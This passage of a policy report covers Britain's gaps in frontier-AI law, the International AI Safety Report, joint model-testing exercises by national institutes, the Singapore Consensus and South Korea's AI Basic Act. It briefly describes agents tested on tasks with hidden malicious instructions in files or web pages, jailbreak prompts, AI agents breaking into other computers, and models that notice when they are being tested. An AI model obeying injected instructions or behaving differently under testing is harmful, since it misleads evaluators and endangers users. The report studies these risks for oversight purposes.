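A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. It found that Britain had no powers to obtain models or halt a release, did not require incident reports, and lacked adequate controls on models that companies use internally. The committee conceded that most developers of the most advanced models are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction.

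### Which models a British duty could reach

Parliament could attach a duty to test either to the models on sale in Britain or to the companies that do business there. The choice would make a large difference to a case like Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Duty on products sold in Britain | Duty on every frontier model from a company selling in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| On general sale, like Fable 5.1 | Applies | Applies |
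| Reserved for US organisations, like Mythos 5.1 | Does not apply | Applies, with penalties against the company's British business |
| Used only inside a US laboratory | Does not apply | Could apply, but British officials would struggle to check |
| Barred from export by Washington | Company cannot sell it in Britain | Company must break US law, pay British penalties or leave Britain |

A testing duty on products would therefore not have covered the model that prompted the debate, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Parliament could avoid this by defining a model as the underlying system instead of the product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, so selling Fable 5.1 in Britain would then give AISI a right to test that model with the safeguards lifted. This would be a fairly modest change in drafting, and easier to defend than a right to test every model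 a foreign company makes.

The law would also have to specify what the developer must hand over. eWeek points out that testing could cover the base model alone, or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The July incidents all involved agents that could act on other computers, so a test of the base model's answers would probably have missed the problem.

Britain would have the most power over Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London. Officials could visit the building, question staff and inspect records, much as American officials could at OpenAI or Anthropic. That would make a British law more useful for overseeing internal deployment than the table suggests. But the developer most rooted in Britain would also face the strictest oversight, so Google could move sensitive work to California.

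A duty could also have helped in September. Nothing public suggests that the White House's request had legal force, so Anthropic could have answered that British law obliged it to share the model. But the administration could then have issued a formal export restriction, as it did in June, and a British statute could not make it legal for Anthropic to break that restriction.

### Whether a developer would leave the British market

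Britain has about 69 million people, less than a sixth of the EU's population, so it can threaten a smaller share of a developer's revenue. Suppose that a company earns $50 billion a year and makes 4 per cent of it in Britain. Leaving would cost:

0.04 × $50 billion = $2 billion a year

This is probably more than the cost of cooperating with a few tests, so a complete exit seems unlikely. But the company could keep selling its older models in Britain and withhold only the new one. Even if it lost all its British revenue for 30 days, the cost would be:

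$2 billion × 30 ÷ 365 = about $164 million

The real loss would be much smaller, because most customers would keep paying for the older models. A developer racing its competitors might therefore launch in the US on time and in Britain a month later, after AISI had finished. British customers would get a tested model, but AISI's findings would come too late to prevent the American launch. A criminal abroad could use the model against a British company during that month.

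If other countries adopted the same test and accepted AISI's results, developers would have more to lose by delaying. A duty in Britain alone would give AISI a reliable right to examine the models Britons use, but only limited influence over when developers launch elsewhere.

### The government's case for voluntary testing

Ministers have a better argument for their approach than reluctance to regulate, because it gave AISI access to frontier models without years of debate over a statute. In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the government was building its own expertise in AISI, developing an industry of private testers, and regulating AI at the point of use (Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange).

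The comparison with the EU supports the government too. AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview in April, while EU officials were still asking for access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1 either. This shows that a law does not by itself give testers access to a model. It is not a fair test of compulsion, however, because ENISA lacks the European Commission's power to demand models, and the Commission had not publicly used that power to obtain Mythos.

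A legal duty could also make developers more guarded. If a test result could lead to a fine or a ban, a company's lawyers would have reason to limit what its engineers told AISI. The institute might receive the finished model, as the law required, but lose access to earlier versions, in which faults are easier to fix. It could also lose staff who joined to do research and did not want to become inspectors. And ministers can say that diplomacy restored AISI's access in October, whereas a legal dispute with Washington might have lasted for years.

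This defence is strong on the quality of access but weak on its reliability. Narayan argued for waiting because AISI had access to all three leading laboratories, but that access failed within two months. His list also omitted Meta and xAI. A voluntary system depends most on the companies least willing to take part, and a statute would at least give them the same duties as their competitors.

Parliament could preserve much of the cooperation by giving the power to demand a model to a separate regulator. AISI would continue to test by agreement, and the regulator would act only if a company refused or ignored a serious finding. Developers would still worry that AISI might pass on what it learned to the regulator, so the law would need to specify when it could. The EU's experience suggests that voluntary cooperation can survive alongside legal powers. OpenAI offered the Commission access to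 a model in the spring of 2026, when enforcement was already due to begin in August.

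## The International AI Safety Report and the network of national institutes

The White House could make AISI wait for new models in September 2026 because nobody had promised Britain access. Two other forms of cooperation are non-binding and require less of companies and Washington. Governments use the International AI Safety Report to agree on what the evidence about AI risks shows, and a network of national testing bodies to agree on how to test models. The US government declined to back the 2026 edition of the report but stayed in the network, and much of what the network now recommends is based on US methods.

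### Who commissions, writes and reviews the report

Governments asked for the report at Bletchley Park in 2023. The British government commissions it and AISI houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter.

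Governments take part through an advisory panel. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The panel gives "technical feedback only" (Bengio, 2025, *Second Key Update*) and endorses no policy. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report from the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI report's process is faster and makes it harder for a government to weaken a finding, but it leaves governments less committed to the result.

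The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts without trying to settle them. On loss of control, for example, the 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This approach is honest, but it allows ministers to quote the report in support of either acting or waiting.

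Bengio has strong public views on the dangers of AI, so the choice of contributors matters. The contributor list in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes Stuart Russell, who had called the Paris summit negligent, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually. It also includes Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, two prominent Chinese scientists.

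### What the editions concluded

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. It found that no existing method could reliably stop a model from producing unsafe output. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may act too late if they wait for firm proof of a danger, but may impose rules that prove unnecessary if they act early.

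Bengio's team then published two shorter updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. Models had become much better at problems that need step-by-step reasoning, and some developers had added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. More companies had adopted safety frameworks, but skilled attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading models.

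The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI. The report concluded that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected and that the evidence for several risks had "grown substantially". It described risk management as "improving but insufficient".

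The law blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that models were less reliable on projects with many steps and in unfamiliar languages.

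### The American refusal to back the 2026 edition

The US backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second. Britain, China and the EU backed the second edition. The Trump administration does not appear to have given a public reason. Its 2025 Action Plan had criticised international bodies for promoting heavy regulation, but that criticism would hardly apply to the safety report, which recommends no regulation.

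The refusal probably did little harm to the science, since American academics kept contributing and the panel never controlled the text. It did more harm to the report's political usefulness. The report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence so that they don't have to argue about the facts before they negotiate. The United States, which has more power over the leading developers than any other government, can now say that it never accepted this account.

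### Few traces in law, and findings that age quickly

Few, if any, laws or regulations appear to rely on the report. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* is typical of how governments use it. It summarises the findings, names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu, and describes the aim as supporting informed policymaking, but does not link the report to any Australian rule. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda, builds on the 2025 edition. The report may have influenced regulation most directly through Bengio, who worked on it and the EU code in the same months, though his work on both does not show that either document depends on the other.

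Critics object that such reports are out of date within months. The half-hour finding allows a rough check. Going from under ten minutes to thirty in a year means that the length of task at least tripled. If that pace merely continued, the figure ten months after publication would be:

30 minutes × 3^(10/12) ≈ 75 minutes

The half-hour figure would therefore be too low by a factor of 2.5 by December 2026, and progress was faster than that. In April, two months after the report came out, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert 20 hours. Its performance was far from reliable, but a reader relying on the February figure would not have expected it to succeed at all.

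The updates are Bengio's answer to this problem, and they help, although the first came almost nine months after the 2025 edition. The better answer is that the parts of the report go out of date at different speeds. Measurements of what models can do go out of date quickly, but the finding that safeguards lag behind capabilities held from one edition to the next, and the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 gave no reason to revise it. A legislator can use the report to decide whether a kind of harm needs a law, but a regulator needs fresh tests to decide whether to allow a particular model.

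The report also has a newer rival, the UN's own scientific panel on AI. The panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### The network's members and the American role

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China backs the International AI Safety Report but does not belong to the network.

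The US started the network and, with Britain and Singapore, led its first joint test. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported doubts about whether the American institute would survive. It survived under the name CAISI, but the US is not among the participants in either joint test the network published in 2025.

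American officials became more active again in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the members in San Diego. The members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that Britain and the US had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name describes the work fairly well, since the members had always spent more time on methods than on judging whether any model was safe.

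Ten days after the report that Washington had declined to back, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) welcomed the network's latest conclusions and noted how many reflected CAISI's work. NIST said that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". This suggests why the administration treated the two forms of cooperation differently. A scientific review of AI's dangers can embarrass a government that opposes regulation, while a common testing method based on an American draft helps American companies that sell abroad.

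### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises, the last in two parts. In all three, the testers cared more about how to test than about the models' scores.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities, autumn 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests |
| Safeguards, June 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 |
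| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One closed, one open-weight | 9 |
| Agents: cyberattacks, July 2025 | UK, EU, Australia | Two open-weight | Not compared |

#### Why institutes got different scores from the same test

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how three institutes gave Meta's Llama-3.1 405B the same public tests. On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore initially measured the model's accuracy at 89.9 per cent, while Britain measured 94.8 per cent and the US 96.4 per cent.

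The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write. A model that reasons correctly but is cut off before giving its answer gets no marks. After Singapore corrected its settings, its score rose to 96.2.

The second gap came from how the teams chose to prompt the model. For a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining the instructions, while the other two teams gave basic ones. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a measure that combines how much of each answer was right with how much of the right answer the model gave.

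Differences of this size would matter a great deal in a law. If a score of 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge triggered extra duties, the same model would have faced them in Washington but not in London, and its developer could have challenged either result. The exercise revealed almost nothing about Llama, because the testers had picked tests they knew were too easy for a leading model. But it showed that institutes have to agree on their settings before anyone can compare their results.

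#### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards built mainly in English hold in other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models tested gave acceptable responses 85 and 74 per cent of the time on average. Results in other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, were generally slightly worse than in English, although on privacy English did worse than some other languages. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

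Another AI model graded the answers, and people who checked the grades disagreed with 18.9 per cent of them in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. They usually disagreed because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human did not. An institute that relied on automatic grading would therefore overestimate the safety of some models, by amounts that differ between languages.

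Some human graders changed their minds when they saw the same answer twice. A Canadian team grading answers in Cantonese found that some prompts no longer described anything unlawful once it applied Canadian law.

#### Agents that use tools

The third exercise was the largest. For the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave agents 156 tasks in each language, along with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal, some were innocent but hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the open-weight model 23 per cent. Even the best results were lower than those in the worst category of the previous exercise, where the models only had to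 answer questions.

An agent passed a criminal task by refusing it, but failed an innocent task if it refused or could not work the tools, so a low pass rate could reflect dangerous behaviour, incompetence or both. The French team concluded that a single overall rate was extremely difficult to interpret. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, enough to explain many of the differences between languages.

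Canada's testers made the most useful discovery, which was that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but left it unfinished because they could not operate the translated tools. The testers expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. A government that tests only today's models in its own language could easily mistake this lack of skill for a safeguard.

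In the cyber part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. They used CAISI's version of one set of challenges, so the exercise drew on American work even though the US had not joined it. Doubling the text a model could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random worsened one model's results but not the other's.

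Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One challenge told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which spoiled four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. Stronger models might have worked around them. Such faults are a problem for regulators because a badly built test makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

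### The guidance of July 2026

After the Mythos evaluation in April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall announced that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models, Reuters reported. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the network's members had already agreed after San Diego. Most are hard to dispute, for example that an evaluation needs a clear purpose and that others should be able to repeat it. Members had not settled whether a test must rest on a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, or how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities.

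The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade. An evaluator should first write down what the test is supposed to measure and check that it does so. The next step is to divide the questions into separate groups:

- a handful for first experiments;
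- typically 70 to 80 per cent for finding the instructions and settings that bring out the model's abilities;
- the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, which the evaluator must not look at beforehand.

Without this separation, an evaluator can tune the instructions to particular questions and report an ability the model lacks. Under the guidance, evaluators should also record every setting, state whether safeguards were on, check automatic grades against human ones, and look for models that cheat or notice they are being tested. Much of this addresses problems from the joint exercises, including those that had made Singapore's scores differ from Washington's.

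The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks, including attempts to break safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave or whether it helps a novice do something dangerous. It leaves agents mostly to other publications, although the members had jointly tested them a year earlier and agents caused the accidents at OpenAI and AISI that same month. It also doesn't explain how to interpret a result, which is where a regulator would most need help.

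Individual members have tried to fill some of the gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Singaporean paper on testing whole AI systems, a French one on what to prioritise when money is short, and a Canadian one that favours openness except about details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. The EU's AI Office contributed to the same series, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The network plans to address AI agents next.

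### Whether shared measurement leads to rules

Supporters of this work hope that governments which agree on evidence and methods will find it easier to agree on rules. Their best example is the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), it was one of the three bodies that ran the cyber tests in 2025. A year later it gained the power to evaluate models itself. The EU code requires companies' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance refers evaluators to that requirement. A company will find it harder to dismiss a bad result if the office followed a method that ten members, including the US, have endorsed.

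The dates weaken the argument, however, because the EU finished its code in July 2025, a year before the guidance existed. Britain has been at the centre of both the report and the network but still has no law on frontier models. At Seoul in 2024, ministers hoped to agree on thresholds for severe risk within a year. The scientific work has continued, but the thresholds have not appeared, because where to set a limit is a political decision about how much danger to accept. Shared science seems to help more with making existing rules enforceable than with getting governments to adopt new ones.

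The guidance could still help a future US regulator. It relies heavily on a NIST draft, so American officials could adopt the allies' improvements without appearing to import foreign rules. The allies would be filling in for the US temporarily and only to a modest extent, since the US never stopped doing the work.

The network's other weakness is that it has no right to examine any model. Its first two exercises used models that anyone could download. The third included a closed model, but nothing suggests that the testers had better access to it than ordinary customers. None of the exercises involved an unreleased model. Members that got early access to models, chiefly Britain and the US, got it through their own agreements with companies.

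The network's technical work has a good defence even if members lack access to new models, because a method developed on an open model also works on a closed one, and each member can apply it to whatever models it can obtain. But a better method is of limited use to Kenya or Australia without a new model to try it on, unless Britain or the US shares its findings. No published commitment requires members to share them. The US and Britain both belonged to the network when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI, and Washington broke no promise to the other members by asking.

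## Singapore, South Korea and India as places for safety cooperation

Three Asian governments have tried to contribute more to AI safety than shared testing methods. Singapore offers a neutral meeting place for American and Chinese researchers, and South Korea has a law that sets duties for developers of the most powerful systems. India has a market of about 1.4 billion people and wants developing countries to have a say in AI safety.

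Of the three, only South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States. Singapore works closely with the American military without a mutual defence treaty, and India avoids formal alliances. Singapore and South Korea belong to the network of national testing bodies, but India does not.

### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

On 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which safety problems researchers should work on first. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting research agenda. It leaves out policy, which made agreement easier because nobody had to take a position on regulation.

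The eight-person planning committee included Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee based its first draft partly on the International AI Safety Report and revised it after several rounds of comments. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed, as did staff from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, and safety organisations such as ControlAI, SaferAI and The Future Society. Everyone contributed in a personal capacity, so the agenda does not commit any company or government.

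It divides the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. Researchers need better tests for dangerous abilities, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers ways to build a trustworthy system. Engineers specify how it should behave, design it to behave that way, and then verify that it does.
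- **Control** covers what happens after release. Operators need ways to monitor a system and intervene when it goes wrong, and society needs ways to adapt to AI's effects.

Cooperation is difficult because the participants' employers and governments compete with one another. Song and colleagues argue that some safety research gives nobody much of a competitive edge. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information on aviation safety. Their examples of research worth sharing include risk thresholds, risk management standards, and ways to verify what a developer has done.

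This argument works well for a test that detects whether a model can help build a weapon, but less well for research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Customers will pay for that reliability, so a company may prefer to keep the method to itself. Aircraft makers also share safety information under regulators who can ground their planes, while few regulators have comparable power over frontier developers.

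### The 2026 edition and the arrival of Chinese companies

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. The new agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, none of which appears on the 2025 list, and of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also took part.

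The arrival of the Chinese companies is the best evidence that Singapore's neutrality is useful, since China does not belong to the network of testing bodies. Singapore can bring American companies and academics together with their Chinese counterparts, but it has not brought in the US government, which has the most power over the American companies. Neither edition lists a contributor from a US federal agency.

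Safety organisations had a more direct role here than in most capitals. The Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, supplied some of the writers and helped run the secretariat. GovAI, SaferAI, ControlAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also contributed.

The 2026 edition adds a fourth research area, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent harm had left gaps. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. Bengio and colleagues therefore want research on limiting the damage when prevention fails, for example by repairing software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

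They also give more attention to loss of control. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI inside their companies, so the people in charge may struggle to understand how the supervision works. The research priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check the supervising AI systems.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. They include "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and making sure people can interrupt it. Least privilege would have been useful to AISI in the July 2026 tests that went wrong.

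Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them and someone to hold developers to account. This limits what Singapore can achieve by hosting research meetings, which can identify good practices but cannot make companies adopt them.

### Singapore's testing tools

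The Singapore AI Safety Institute has done much of the work in the network's joint tests. The Singaporean government also publishes tools that companies can use on their own systems. Schwab and colleagues, who studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, describe four sets of Singaporean guidance and tools, which cover adversarial testing, the security of training data, and resistance to hidden instructions that hijack a model. One of them, AI Verify, is among the few government toolkits that list specific technical attacks.

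No company has to use them. The only firm promise in this area is the government's commitment, in its 2023 AI strategy, to test frontier models itself. A separate framework recommends that companies report serious incidents but does not specify how serious an incident has to be.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, argued for careful preparation in AI policy at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she gave the example of the Airbus A380, whose wake can endanger smaller aircraft. Officials could not guess the safe following distance and had to study it under different conditions. She wanted AI policy to develop in the same way, with general frameworks followed by better practical tests.

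Her example is a good argument for testing before setting a rule. It also shows a remaining gap in Singapore's AI policy. Pilots have to keep the distance once aviation officials have set it, but AI developers can ignore the results of Singapore's tests.

### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the Act's duties for frontier AI as a world first. The EU's duties had begun almost six months earlier, so the claim holds only among countries legislating on their own.

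The Act requires companies to label some AI-generated content, take precautions with "high-impact" systems in fields such as energy and transport, and manage the risks of the most powerful systems. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that the last two sets of duties are separate and can both apply to the same system.

The duties for the most powerful systems are in Article 32. The news site ZDNet Korea explained in November 2026 that a system must meet all three of these conditions:

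1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks during development and use. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the draft rules extended the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market. An American developer therefore cannot avoid the law just by training its model in California.

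The Act resembles the EU's rules in outline but contains much less detail. Schwab and colleagues found that it does not mention any catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act also did not create a channel for reporting serious incidents, although the ministry was consulting on a notice that might partly provide one.

In voluntary guidelines, South Korea's financial regulator asks financial companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or may occur. This covers some near misses, which the EU code of practice normally leaves out. But the guidelines do not apply to AI developers.

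It is less clear whether South Korean law requires developers to test their models. Schwab and colleagues conclude that only EU law does, but in the same study they list Article 30 of the South Korean Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The law clearly imposes a duty to assess and reduce risks, but Schwab and colleagues do not settle how much testing a developer must do.

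### Which models meet the South Korean threshold

South Korea's computation threshold is the same as California's. The 400-billion-parameter model from the EU example, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is well below it, so the model would fall outside Article 32 in South Korea even though it would count as a systemic risk in the EU.

A developer could bring a model of that size up to the South Korean threshold by training it on more data. The amount of text needed would be:

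10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 tokens

This is about 42 trillion tokens, almost three times the 15 trillion in the example. Even then, the model would have to meet the other two conditions.

Unlike the EU, South Korea does not presume that a system above its computation threshold is risky enough to regulate. A developer could therefore accept that its model exceeds the threshold and still dispute whether the model could cause broad and serious harm.

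When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, South Korean or foreign, met the conditions, according to Jie. It does not appear to have published a list of covered models since, and no current model is publicly known to be covered. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well have passed 10^26 operations, but that alone would not bring them under Article 32.

### Local representatives, small fines and a year of grace

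Some foreign AI companies without an address or office in South Korea must name a local representative. According to International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commerce Department, this applies to a company that meets any one of these tests:

| Measure | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won ($662 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won ($6.6 million) |
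| Average daily users in South Korea over three months | 1 million |

South Korean officials expected OpenAI and Google to be among the companies required to appoint a local representative, according to the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and dealing with safety reports, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). This gives officials someone who is subject to South Korean law, even when the company's engineers and records are abroad.

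South Korea's fines are too small to worry a frontier developer. The maximum is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The €1.2 billion maximum in the earlier EU example is more than 50,000 times as much. There are no criminal penalties. Jie reports that the government can impose a fine only after a company ignores an order to correct a problem, but Cooley lists other grounds, including failure to name a representative and refusal to allow an inspection.

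South Korea's science ministry can order a developer to suspend a service that threatens safety, which Cooley notes is the more serious power. The developer could lose all its South Korean revenue from the service, but the order would not affect the model's use in other countries.

None of this had been seriously tested by early December 2026. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally not investigate or fine companies. The International Trade Administration describes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The grace period could end in January 2027, but officials have said they may extend it.

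The American guide advises US companies to check whether they comply with South Korea's AI law before they launch a product there. Commerce Department staff routinely give exporters such advice, so it does not amount to approval of the law, but the tone is very different from the administration's threats over European rules. Because the law has small fines and a long grace period, Washington has little to object to, though developers also have little reason to change their plans.

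### South Korea's institute and the race to catch up

The Act gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis for assessing safety. Its researchers contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus and took part in one of the network's joint tests. But the institute can only advise on a model and has no enforcement powers. The science ministry, which is also responsible for promoting the South Korean AI industry, can order changes.

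For 2027, the ministry planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. A lawmaker from the governing party obtained the figures.

The ratio makes safety look more neglected than it is, because chips and data centres cost far more than researchers. At January's exchange rate, the safety money comes to nearly $20 million, about twice what CAISI was due to receive in 2026. But the $20 million has to pay for all the ministry's work on safety and trust, and Britain gave AISI several times as much in a single increase that October.

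In September 2026, when American developers were discussing a slowdown, Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and a deputy prime minister, argued that slowing down means something very different for a country trying to catch up than for one in the lead. He said South Korea should accelerate research and industrial use while making sure that its safeguards worked (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*).

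The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened the case for faster AI development in South Korea. In August, the presidential adviser Ha Jung-woo cited the American controls on Mythos 5 as a reason to keep developing AI at home, and warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The government plans a 4.7 trillion won programme to build frontier AI, starting in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

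If that programme succeeds, South Korean officials will have easy access to a frontier developer. But they would be regulating a project their own government had paid for, which could make them reluctant to delay it.

South Korean lawmakers have proposed both tightening and loosening the Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that they introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the government designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance. Others would ease the labelling rules or make it easier to train models on data. The bills show some interest in stricter rules, but all nine were at an early stage in August and do not yet change what a developer must do.

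### Frontier risks at the New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Stuart Russell praised India there for championing the idea that everyone on Earth should have a say over AI. Safety organisations used the summit to raise the risks of frontier AI with governments that had little contact with the leading laboratories.

AI Safety Connect, a group that meets at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly, held a full day of panels and demonstrations, as well as private discussions in which industry leaders considered their shared responsibility for safety. Its sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, and its partners included the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian charity. At another session on 20 February, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia joined the head of the OECD and a vice-president of the World Bank.

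Digital Watch reports that the speakers emphasised different dangers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted to slow the race to build AI smarter than people. He said companies could not slow down alone because they feared their competitors. Gobind Singh Deo, the Malaysian minister, was concerned about online fraud, scams and deepfakes, which were already harming people in his region. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank pointed out that poorer countries often receive AI systems that developers built for other conditions and other people's tolerance for risk.

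Osama Manzar, who runs the Digital Empowerment Foundation, disagreed with the usual idea of AI safety. He compared AI safety to road safety, which aims to protect people from cars. On this view, a government should worry less about whether a model meets a technical standard and more about how it affects people.

Both Tallinn and Deo want institutions that can hold companies to a standard. Malaysia established the ASEAN AI Safety Network while chairing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025. Deo wanted the network to survive changes of government and warned that standards without enforcement would be weak in practice.

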